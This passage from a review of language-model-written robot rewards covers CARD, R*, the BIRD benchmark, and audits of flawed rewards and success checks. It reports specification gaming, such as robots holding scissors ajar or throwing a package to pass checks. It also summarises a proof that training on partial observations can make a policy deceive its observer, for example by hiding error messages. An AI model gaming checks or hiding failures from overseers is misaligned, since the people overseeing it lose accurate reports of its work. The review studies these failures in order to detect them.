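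CARD's comparison is also cruder than a language model's. It can't rank two failures, so it couldn't have ranked Zeng and Xu's five attempts at pushing the scissors, all of which fell short of the target. With ten attempts and three successes, it can compare 21 of the 45 pairs, and with no successes it can't compare any. It also can't tell a good success from a bad one, such as a drawer pulled by its handle from one wrenched open by its edge. But it doesn't misread small numbers or misinterpret the task description, and it uses no tokens.

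Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six tasks from ManiSkill2 and six from Meta-World, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, using GPT-4 and five seeds. On 10 of the 12 tasks, its policies roughly matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards, and on 3 they clearly did better. CARD matched or beat Eureka and Text2Reward on every task. It used about 14,200 tokens per task, about 1/47 of Eureka's total, mainly because it made 3 queries instead of 96.

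More rounds of revision did not always improve performance. Sun and colleagues compared one, two and three rounds on nine tasks, and two rounds did best or about as well as one or three on seven of them. A third round brought large gains on two harder tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but considerably worsened performance on pressing a handle and turning a tap. The team suspects that a language model asked to improve an already good reward can introduce unwanted changes.

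The door-unlocking task shows what the ranking check contributed. After the first round of training, GPT-4 changed the weights, removed a term for orientation that it had never filled in and added one for rotation, but the success rate didn't improve. In the second round, CARD's feedback was that successful attempts should score higher than failed ones. GPT-4 then added a large reward for completing the task, refined the term for gripping and dropped the rotation term, and the success rate rose significantly.

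A large completion bonus is also the easiest way to pass the check, because a big enough bonus makes every success outscore every failure, however poor the other terms are. A reward could then pass and still guide the robot badly on the way to its first success. The robot did learn this task, perhaps because of the improved gripping term. When Sun and colleagues removed the ranking feedback on three tasks, including this one, performance dropped, but it also dropped when they removed either of the other kinds of report.

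CARD depends on the simulator's success check more than self-alignment does. The check supplies every preference as well as the success rates in the reports, so a reward that passes can match the designer's intention only as closely as the check does. CARD also cannot start without a program that recognises success, which a robot in a home or workshop usually lacks.

### R*: programs that vote

In R*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) returned to comparisons from a language model, but had the model write programs that make the comparisons. Like self-alignment, R* separates the structure of a reward from its numerical parameters, but it keeps improving both, which self-alignment does not.

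To search for the reward's structure, the system maintains a population of reward programs, each built from separate modules. A drawer reward, for example, might have one module for reaching and another for pulling. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system also swaps modules between programs, so a good reaching term from one can be combined with a good pulling term from another. The search can therefore add a missing feature, which self-alignment cannot do once GPT-4 has written its first program.

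To set the reward's parameters, the language model writes several critic programs, each of which compares two segments of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. The critics vote, and R* keeps the high-confidence labels. It then fits the parameters to those labels by preference learning, the same general approach as in self-alignment.

A critic program has several advantages over a language model that reads ten lines of text. It always compares 0.0651 with 0.0650 correctly, it can process thousands of pairs without further queries, and a person can read its code to see which criteria it uses. It can also examine a stretch of behaviour instead of only the last step.

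According to the conference's plain-language summary of R*, the method uses five critics and keeps a label when at least three agree. This rule filters out doubtful pairs only if critics can return a tie or give no answer. If every critic had to choose one of the two segments in a pair, at least three would always agree and the rule would discard nothing.

Voting helps most when critics make different mistakes. If five critics were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time. The majority would be no better than any one critic if they all overlooked the same thing. Critics written by one language model for one task description probably share some mistakes but not all.

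Li and colleagues report that R* produced better rewards than strong earlier methods, and did so more efficiently. R* outperformed both Eureka and human-designed rewards on eight Isaac Gym tasks and a collection of dexterous-hand tasks. These results reflect the combined effects of new structures, voting critics and fitted parameters, so they don't show how accurate the critics were.

The critics need a record of the robot's behaviour from the simulator, but that record contains only measurements, not judgements of the behaviour. A search over a population also needs a score to decide which programs survive, and the choice of score determines how independent the search is of the language model. Eureka uses the simulator's success check as this score. Scores based on the critics' votes would work without such a check, but would leave both the proposals and the selection to programs that the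 same language model had written.

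## Errors that the ranking comparison cannot reveal

Comparisons can correct a reward only when they contradict it, whether they come from R*'s critic programs or from GPT-4 reading ten lines of text. In self-alignment, they reveal a fault in the reward if the ten attempts include a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order, the text given to the judge distinguishes the two, and the judge interprets the difference correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the number of ranking discrepancies can fall to zero while the fault remains.

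Zeng and colleagues plotted this number for the cube task. It dropped quickly early in training, jumped when the robot learned a new part of the task, and then settled near zero. At least six kinds of error would produce the same curve as a correct reward.

### A quantity that no feature records

Suppose a robot opens the same drawer twice. Both times, the gripper follows the same path, touches the handle at the same step and leaves the drawer equally far open. But it squeezes with a force of 20 newtons in one attempt and 90 in the other, which is enough to crack the handle. Both attempts get the same reward because none of the reward's features records force.

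The reward program receives the same features both times, so the two attempts have the same return $R$. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a judge prefers the gentle pull as

$$P(\text{gentle} \succ \text{crushing}) = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{e^{\beta R} + e^{\beta R}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This holds for any weights and for any thresholds or bonuses inside the program, so no answer about this pair can make one choice of numbers more probable than another.

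The judge reads the final values of the same features, so the two lines it compares are identical. Even a perfect judge of that text can only declare a tie or guess. A guess adds $\log 2$ to the loss whatever the weights are, so it does not change the fitted weights.

When a designer leaves a quantity out of the reward, the judge does not receive it either. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the option of using a reading of the contact force at the gripper, but the drawer reward it wrote records only whether there is contact. Their prompt encouraged such omissions by asking for features directly related to the task and as few "additional considerations" as possible.

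Adding force to the judge's text would reveal the fault but not fix it, because the reward would still give both pulls the same return. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn, even if the reward is a neural network. Its remedy is to have a person teach the robot the missing feature separately.

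A better-informed judge can even make the reward worse if the reward network lacks a feature that the judge uses. Tien and colleagues removed the food's position from a reward network's inputs but trained the network on comparisons that still took that position into account. The network then relied more heavily on the distance from spoon to mouth. It also gave weight to one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which mattered to the task.

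Extra observations help only if they come from the right sensor. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) points out that a robot hand can look the same from a distance whether it is not touching a cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly. Touch sensors can distinguish the three. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), policies with touch and no wrist camera succeeded more often on three contact-heavy tasks than policies with a wrist camera and no touch, and the difference was significant on two of them. The experiment used one robot and one training seed, and it tested policies, not judges. But a judge that watches video would have the same difficulty with grip force.

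### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when a person compares attempts after seeing only part of each one. In their model, the person forms a belief about what lies behind each observation and prefers the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')]\big)$$

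Here $o$ and $o'$ are the two observations, and $G$ lists the true return of every possible course of events. Each row of the table $\mathbf{B}$ gives the probabilities that the person assigns to those courses of events after a given observation. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The judge's answers depend on the true returns only through their averages over outcomes it cannot tell apart. Suppose a judge that cannot detect force assigns equal probability to a successful pull being gentle or crushing. One owner values both kinds at 10 points, while another values a gentle pull at 20 and a crushing one at 0. Both average 10, so the judge would give the same answers for either owner, however many pairs it compared.

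Lang and colleagues call the set of these undetectable differences the "ambiguity". They prove that comparisons determine the returns, up to a constant, only when the ambiguity is zero. Unlike potential-based shaping, these differences can change which policy is best. For example, the second owner wants a gentle robot, while the first doesn't care whether it is gentle.

They also prove a result about training that treats a partial view as complete. The result assumes that observations are deterministic, that the trained policy is optimal for what the observer sees but not for the true return, and that the truly best policy would not look optimal to the observer. Under these conditions, training has at least one of two effects. The policy may make the observer overestimate it more, as when a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation. Or it may sacrifice true return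 to avoid being underestimated, as when the assistant produces long logs that the user doesn't want.

Modelling the observer's limits is a partial remedy. In four small simulated cases, a learner with an accurate model of what the observer could see and believed found the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ambiguity was too large. The standard learner never found the best policy. Self-alignment doesn't model what GPT-4 assumes about the parts of an attempt it can't see.

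### A fault before the last step

Some faults involve quantities that the reward measures, but occur at a time the judge doesn't see. In a ranking example for the peg task, each line of text records whether the robot is in collision at the last step. If the arm hit the box at step 40 and backed away, its line would read the same as if it had never touched anything. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks that can be judged by the final configuration, but not tasks such as walking in an S shape.

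The reward counts collisions at every step, so it can rank two attempts correctly when the judge does not. Suppose it gives 1 point per step for each metre the drawer is open and subtracts 1 point for each step in collision. In one attempt, the arm scrapes the cabinet for 10 steps, then holds the drawer 20 centimetres open for 50 steps, and scores 0. In another, the arm touches only the handle, holds the drawer 18 centimetres open for 50 steps, and scores 9.

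The reward ranks the clean attempt higher. The judge reads that neither arm is in collision and that the scraping arm opened its drawer further, so it ranks the scraping attempt higher. The algorithm flags the discrepancy and treats the judge as correct. To match the judge's order, the refit must set the weight on pulling to more than ten times the collision penalty, which strengthens the incentive to scrape the cabinet.

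Zeng and colleagues used only the last step of each attempt because a record of hundreds of steps would be long and make the useful information hard to find. Adding a count of collision steps and the largest value of each feature would reveal this fault with only a few more numbers per attempt.

### A misreading that designer and judge share

GPT-4 treated "open the cabinet drawer" as a yes-or-no state, so it ranked three partly opened drawers by the position of the gripper. The table shows its input numbers, and the last column applies Zeng and colleagues' published drawer reward to them, using the starting weights. This calculation omits contact and collisions, which the input doesn't include, and a constant that is the same for all three attempts.

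| GPT-4's rank | Drawer position | Distance to drawer | Alignment | Printed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.0088 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | −0.19 |
| Middle | 0.0510 | 0.1748 | 0.9866 | −0.32 |
| Worst | 0.0651 | 0.6472 | 0.7687 | −1.29 |

The printed reward produces the same wrong order as GPT-4 did, even though it includes a term for how far the drawer has moved. It counts the gripper's distance twice, and the weight on pulling would have to rise from 1 to about 21 before the most open drawer scored higher than the least open one. A designer and a judge can therefore agree on a wrong order for different reasons. The column is only an illustration, because the run that produced this ranking used different features and because returns cover every step.

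Zeng and colleagues document a misreading by the judge, but they don't report a reward that contained the same misreading. That a reward could contain it is an inference from the method's use of one model both to produce the reward and to judge. For example, a reward might give a fixed bonus for any opening and add points for good alignment. This reward would agree with the ranking in the table, so the algorithm would have nothing to correct.

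If the judge alone misread the task, its ranking would differ from the reward's, but the algorithm would change the reward to fit the misreading. A clearer task description helped in the documented case. A different judge would help only if it understood the original description differently.

### Behaviour missing from the ten attempts

The jumps in the number of discrepancies during the cube task suggest that some disagreements appear only once the robot does something new. A reward can therefore have serious errors on behaviours that have not been sampled.

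Suppose 2 percent of the current policy's attempts wrench the drawer open by its edge. Five new attempts will miss this behaviour about 90 percent of the time. If the rate stayed the same for 20 updates, the chance of missing the behaviour every time would fall to about 13 percent. But the algorithm stops once the success rate is satisfactory, so it never checks habits that a policy picks up later. A new policy trained on the final reward could also behave in ways that no earlier sample contained.

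The replay buffer helps only if the training algorithm keeps one. Its attempts are sorted into bins by the reward under test, so if pulling by the edge earns the same reward as pulling by the handle, both fall into the same bin. If that bin holds 990 handle pulls and 10 edge pulls, a single draw has a 1 percent chance of being an edge pull. Sorting by gripper position would separate the two kinds of pull.

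Tien and colleagues compared rewards learned from noisy comparisons with rewards learned from error-free ones. The rewards from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward on the behaviour used for learning, but further from it where it mattered, on the behaviour that the trained policies went on to adopt.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a more deliberate way to choose attempts. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot infers from the demonstrations which features the person neglected. It then asks about pairs of motions that differ in those features and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this method outperformed the standard one by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. It needs a list of candidate features, so it could direct attention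 to grip force only if force were on the list.

### The right order with the wrong margins

A reward can rank every attempt correctly and still favour the wrong policy if outcomes are uncertain. In this made-up example, the judge's text records any damage to the drawer:

| | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer broken | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer half open | 6 | 2 |
| Drawer fully open | 10 | 10 |
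| Careful pull: always half open | 6 | 2 |
| Fast pull: fully open or broken, with equal chances | 5 | 5 |

Both columns rank the three outcomes in the same order, so comparing any pair of attempts shows no discrepancy. But the careful pull is better on the true values, and a robot trained on the learned reward will pull fast.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of attempts, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. A judge that makes mistakes can reveal more if its errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because asking it about the same pair many times then shows how close the two attempts are in reward.

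Preference data rarely show how much better one option is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't always help, because people would almost always prefer text without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model would then treat the two improvements as equally important. Rankings of varied attempts can still limit the ratio between two reward weights, but self-alignment counts each preference equally, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation because some successful peg insertions are much better than others.

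Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there are always some objectives for which the trained language model falls far short of the best one available. The worst-case gap grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies the model can use. Their proof concerns models that cannot always tell which strategy suits a query. A robot that can't tell a stiff drawer from a loose one is in a similar position.

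One remedy is to ask how much better one attempt is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay for an improved answer, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Each judgment took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a simple comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. The method may work less well with a language model judge, which handles exact numbers poorly.

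Another option is to ask for preferences between gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that these preferences determine the reward up to changes that don't affect the best policy. In the drawer example, the judge could choose between a drawer that is certainly half open and a gamble with equal chances of a fully open drawer and a broken one. The half-open drawer is better under the true values, but the gamble is better under the learned reward, so the disagreement would expose the error.

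### A feature that does not measure what its name suggests

In Popov and colleagues' brick task, the reward measured the height of the brick's underside, which rises when the robot flips the brick. If a language model had judged those attempts from a line of text giving the "brick height", it would have used the same misleading number, and both the model and the reward would have ranked a flipped brick above one lying flat.

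GPT-4's drawer reward has a similar fault, because its "alignment" term measures distance. A gripper close to the handle but at the wrong angle scores well on alignment, and a judge that sees only the term's name and value has no evidence of the error. Names influence the judge. In the yes-or-no drawer case, GPT-4 cited better alignment as a reason for its ranking.

Experiments on code show that misleading names influence language models even when the correct information is available. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of variables and functions with neutral placeholders or names from unrelated programs, without changing what the code did. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or misleading, and the models' answers often followed the false names. The models included GPT-3.5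 and GPT-4o mini, which are close in age to the GPT-4 that Zeng and colleagues used. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names also led models to make more high-confidence mistakes.

Giving the judge the reward's code might help. Shen and colleagues found that names had less effect when a model could work out the answer from nearby code, and the faulty alignment term is a single line. The ranking prompt that Zeng and colleagues print includes no code, although the prompt in Zeng and Xu's earlier version does.

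The ranking comparison can't reveal a false measurement if both the reward and the judge use it. It can catch a wrong sign in the reward, such as giving more points for being further from the handle, because a judge that ranked closer attempts higher would produce a different ranking.

### Would a low success rate expose the fault?

Self-alignment responds when the robot fails, even if the rankings agree, and a robot trained on a faulty reward will often fail. This works only if the success check measures what the reward gets wrong.

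ManiSkill2's success test would reveal the error in the yes-or-no drawer example. According to Hao Su Lab's *Environments*, the documentation for ManiSkill2, a drawer must be at least 90 percent open and stationary to count as a success. A robot that opened it slightly and stopped would fail every time, even if the designer and judge were both satisfied. Whether the error would be fixed is less certain, because GPT-4 also chooses which weights to change and may find little to fix if it counts any opening as success.

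The check doesn't help with a crushed handle because it measures neither force nor damage. *ManiSkill* (2021), which introduced the drawer task, states that the benchmark does "not constrain how the door/drawer is opened" and allows a robot to grab the side of a door. In the example with the wrong margins, the check would favour the worse policy, because a half-open drawer never counts as a success and the careful pull would score zero.

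The chair task shows that detecting a fault may not be enough to fix it. *ManiSkill2* (2023) requires the chair to end up close to its target, stationary and upright. GPT-4's printed reward for the task has terms for approaching the chair, moving it to the target and avoiding collisions, but none for keeping it upright. If the robot tipped the chair over in 30 percent of attempts and otherwise succeeded, its success rate would be 70 percent, above the 50 percent threshold used with SAC, so GPT-4 would suggest no changes. If the success rate fell below the threshold, GPT-4 could adjust only the existing weights, which might make the robot push more gently but could not directly penalise tipping.

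A more detailed check can cover the whole motion. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for tidying a home, separately labels runs in which the robot completes a task and then collides too much. It also labels a run a "dubious success" if the robot opens something and then accidentally closes it. These labels would reveal some faults that a judge reading only the last step would miss, but they don't measure grip force.

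The table shows which remedies can expose each error. Repairing the reward may also require a new feature or a corrected formula.

| Error | More observation | Different judge | Wider sampling | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity absent from the features | Yes, with the right sensor | Not from the same text | No | If it measures that quantity |
| Fault before the last step | Yes, with a summary of the whole attempt | Not from the same text | No | If it covers the whole motion |
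| Shared misreading of the task | No | If it reads the task correctly | No | If its author read the task correctly |
| Behaviour missing from the sample | No | No | Yes | If the behaviour occurs during the test |
| Right order, wrong margins | No | Only if asked about margins or gambles | No | If it averages correctly valued outcomes |
| Miscomputed or misnamed feature | Yes, with the code or a separate measurement | Not from the same text | No | If it measures the quantity correctly |

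## Audits of rewards written by language models

A reward can contain any of these errors without producing a ranking discrepancy. To find out how often language models make these errors, researchers have to examine the rewards or the robots trained on them. Several groups did so in 2026.

### How many generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted two kinds of failure in rewards that two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, had produced for 20 simulated tasks. In each task, two robot hands had to do something like throw an object from one to the other or open a pair of scissors. URDP has a language model revise the structure of a reward while a statistical search sets its weights.

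| Failure | Definition | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The robot earns a high reward but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Optimisation collapse | Reward and success rate both stay near zero during training | 21.2% | 12.6% |

A reward can't fail in both ways, so the two failure rates can be added. Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards failed in one way or the other, as did about a sixth of URDP's.

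In the scissors task, the language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the robot gamed it by holding them slightly open to collect the reward at every step. Resting the hand on the drawer handle is the same fault. In a task where the hands had to lift a pot, the language model rewarded the pot's upward speed. This signal was so noisy that the robot learned nothing, which counts as collapse.

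Yang and colleagues define gaming in words, and their definition relies on the success check, so it excludes robots that pass the check in a way nobody wants, such as opening a drawer by its edge. It can also include cases where the reward was sound and the robot only needed more training, because a shaped reward gives credit for partial progress. The true rate of reward hacking could therefore be higher or lower than 10.4 percent.

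The failure rates also cover only the two older methods, one of which came from an overlapping team, so they don't show that Yang and colleagues' own method fails less often. That method starts by varying the weights of about 140 rewards across 4,200 training runs on 14 tasks. It estimates from the results which reward terms affect success, and a language model then leaves the other terms out of new rewards. On six unfamiliar tasks, robots trained on these rewards succeeded 85 percent of the time on average. When the language model guessed which terms mattered without these estimates, the average fell to 9 percent. Self-alignment also relies on a language model's judgment of which terms matter, both when GPT-4 writes the reward and when it suggests which weights to change.

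### Payments that add up

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring faults in reward programs. Nine of their 13 tasks were small grid puzzles, some of which require an agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the rewards.

One of the most damaging faults the audit found is called reward flooding. The program gives a small reward at every step, and these add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One program gave 0.02 points for each step forward, so a hundred steps earned 2 points, while reaching the goal in these puzzles earned at most 1. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. Another program gave 0.01 points per step for holding the key.

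The other common fault was code that didn't match the environment. Some programs used the numbers for "turn left" and "move forward" as compass directions, or tried to read data that the puzzle didn't supply. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

Wang and colleagues describe these faults without counting them, but they did measure how much an agent's success depends on its reward. They trained agents on five rewards for one key-and-door puzzle, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 percent. On a puzzle with lava, agents trained on a generated reward succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for agents trained only on the sparse reward for reaching the goal.

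Failure rates also depend on the prompt and the model. In the key-and-door puzzle, Haiku's first attempts led to an average success rate of 58 percent with a short prompt. With a longer prompt that described every action and data field and warned against the known faults, the average was 79 percent for Haiku, 91 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the programs the researchers went on to use had invalid actions or undocumented data fields. A rate such as Eureka's 10.4 percent therefore applies to one model, one prompt and one set of tasks.

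Wang and colleagues also built an automatic warning for reward hacking. It prompts the language model to revise the reward when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 percent of the time, a criterion similar to Yang and colleagues' definition of gaming. In a small test with three seeds, removing the warning raised success on one puzzle from 71 to 100 percent, which suggests that the warning had been prompting changes to good rewards.

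The warning failed completely on two running tasks that had no success check. The software recorded a success rate of zero for every robot, so a robot that ran well always triggered the warning. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

### Six methods under equal conditions

Researchers who propose a new method usually run the older methods themselves for comparison. The developers of CARD and R*, for example, reported the advantages of their own methods over Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for running such methods under the same conditions, and compared six of them.

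Three of the six were Eureka, CARD and R*. REvolve maintains several separate populations of rewards, and RF-Agent searches a branching tree of revisions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the sixth, RDA, which replaces the success rate with a vision-language model's scores for images of the robot's attempts.

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, with the same training algorithm and budget on each task. Ten of the 21 tasks came from Meta-World, five from the MuJoCo simulator, four from Assistax, in which a robot arm cares for a patient, and two from HumanoidBench, in which a humanoid walks or crawls.

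REvolve did best on three of the four task groups and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the margin of uncertainty. CARD scored lower, but it used only about a tenth as much training and was run only on Meta-World and MuJoCo.

Under equal conditions, most of the advantages over Eureka that these methods' developers had reported were too small to detect. A comparison by a method's own developers can show that the method works on their tasks and that it beats the older method as they set it up. That setup can matter a great deal, as when Zeng and colleagues gave Eureka only five epochs of training per round. BIRD does not include self-alignment, so that method's advantage over Eureka has had no comparable test.

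The BIRD comparison also has limits. The researchers halved the number of candidate rewards per round for Eureka, REvolve and R* and cut REvolve's populations from 13 to 3, which may have helped some methods more than others. They also entered two new methods of their own, which ranked first and second. They had developed these methods on some of the test tasks, but the ranking stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

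They also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model its last four exchanges

Reporting how each reward term changed during training had no clear benefit, although Eureka had done worse without this information in Ma and colleagues' own test.

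### What changes from one round to the next

The BIRD researchers suspected that later revisions mainly adjust weights. They measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's reference reward, but didn't count the revisions of each kind.

Their measure, called EPIC, first removes any potential-based bonus from both rewards, since such a bonus doesn't affect the best policy. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

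$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards at a distance of 0 have the same best policies, and two unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

Over five rounds of revision, the rewards' average distance from the reference rose slightly for every method tested on Meta-World, by at most 0.06. The distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. A reward's distance from the reference was also almost useless for predicting how well its policy would score.

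These results are consistent with mere weight tuning but don't prove it, because a reward can change a lot and still end up equally far from the reference. The distance can also miss loopholes, because the researchers sampled steps from a policy that was already good at the task, so the sample contains few of the strange behaviours that a faulty reward might encourage. The learned reward in the earlier broken drawer example would look correct on such a sample.

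If later rounds mostly tune weights, self-alignment could do much of that tuning with fewer calls to a language model. With either approach, a feature missing from the first program would then probably stay missing.

Feedback helped on some difficult tasks. The researchers had Eureka generate 16 candidate rewards, either all in one round or spread over several. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, which included opening a drawer, a single round gave the worst results.

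### Robots that succeed in the wrong way

Lee and colleagues tested both whether robots follow the instruction and whether they pass the success check. In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. A robot trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead and still passed the success check.

Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 videos of each robot's attempts and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how well the robot followed its instruction. They converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

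| Tasks | Reward | Follows the instruction | Passes the success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks (ManiSkill) | Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks (HumanoidBench) | Hand-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's rewards looked slightly better by success rate alone, but the robots trained with them followed instructions much less closely.

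RDA's first rewards for the package task had a similar fault. The robot leaned its torso against the box and soon delivered it every time, but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. The vision-language model detected from the images that the hands were barely touching the box, and rewrote the reward function so that forward movement earned reward only while both hands touched it. After further revisions, the score reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

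These scores probably overstate RDA's advantage over Eureka. GPT-5 chose RDA's rewards by looking at images of the robot, and GPT-4.1, a related model from the same company, then graded the results in much the same way. Eureka received no visual feedback, so its rewards were never selected for what GPT-4.1 measured. The video of the thrown package is strong evidence regardless of who grades it, but human graders still need to confirm the size of the gap.

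In the BIRD study, two of the authors watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
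|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were often too generous because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's reward scored the clips higher than the raters did. It gives credit for staying upright and moving forward, but the raters saw little that they would call walking or crawling. They gave nearly every clip a very low rating, so the ratings varied too little for a high correlation to be likely.

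Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench clips earned more than 75 percent of the reward needed to count as a success, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. To check whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained robots. In Assistax, a robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

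Two raters are enough to establish findings like these, because the simulator provides the force reading and anyone can see that a robot is hopping backwards. One such case proves that the reward allows behaviour its designers didn't intend.

Two raters can't establish how common such behaviour is. The clips also came from only two tasks, and the researchers picked them to cover a range of scores. All nine high-scoring clips looked unnatural. If they were a random sample, that would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 72 percent of such policies look unnatural. The same sampling problem affects the researchers' finding that 15 percent of clips with high completion ratings looked unnatural.

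On the clips that both raters scored, they also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Both helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose. A larger group of outsiders might disagree even more about how a robot should scratch an arm, which the task descriptions usually don't specify.

### Rewards on real robots

Movements that succeed in simulation can also damage a real robot or fail on one. To address this, DrEureka (2024), an extension of Eureka, adds an instruction to the prompt asking for stable, smooth motion. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, DrEureka then finds how far each physical property of the simulator can change before the policy fails. The language model uses these ranges to plan varied training conditions, and the researchers compare the resulting policies on the real robot. Lee and colleagues credit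 the added instruction with making the rewards harder to hack. The instruction states a requirement that the success score leaves out, much as "use the door handles" did in Text2Reward.

Yang and colleagues tested rewards on real robot movements without using the rewards to train a robot. People remotely controlled a robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, giving 625 success-failure pairs per task. Rewards that a language model wrote in one pass scored the success higher in only 54 percent of pairs on average, barely better than chance. When the model also had the estimates of which terms affect success, the average was 96.5 percent.

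A test like this can expose a bad reward before any training. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because people acting out a failure are unlikely to produce the tricks that a robot discovers in training. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards did well on a similar test, but robots trained on them often failed.

### Errors in the success checks

Most of these studies assume the benchmark's success check is correct, but the checks contain mistakes too. A September 2026 audit, which Li and colleagues cite in their survey, found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks for simulated robot manipulation.

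*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) followed in November with an automated audit of every task in three benchmarks. Its tool, SimAudit, stages situations in the simulator that a check might misclassify, using realistic robot motion where possible. It then compares the check's result with images from several angles. In one false success, the robot was still holding a computer mouse above the stand it was supposed to put the mouse on.

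Some checks use the wrong quantity, such as those in the RoboTwin benchmark that read the gripper's commanded position, which can differ from its actual position. Other checks test the right condition at the wrong time. The BIRD experiments counted an attempt at a Meta-World task as a success if it satisfied the check at any single step, so a robot could push an object onto its target, knock it off again and still pass.

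A check can also work as written but fail to detect damage along the way. The survey by Li and colleagues describes SafeVLA-Bench, which applies safety rules to the full record of each attempt. Some policies for tabletop tasks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time but behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 percent of attempts. In the RoboCasa benchmark, 38 to 56 percent of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

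The number of bugs in a benchmark doesn't show how many of its verdicts are wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* cites a survey of success checks which found that researchers report error rates far less often than the success rates that depend on them. Even a low error rate can lead a method to choose a bad reward if it uses the check to compare rewards. Suppose Eureka compares 16 rewards for a drawer task. Fifteen of them train robots that open the drawer 60 percent of the time. The last trains a robot that never opens it but passes the check in 70 percent of attempts. The check is wrong in less than 5 percent of all attempts, but Eureka still picks the reward whose robot never opens the drawer.

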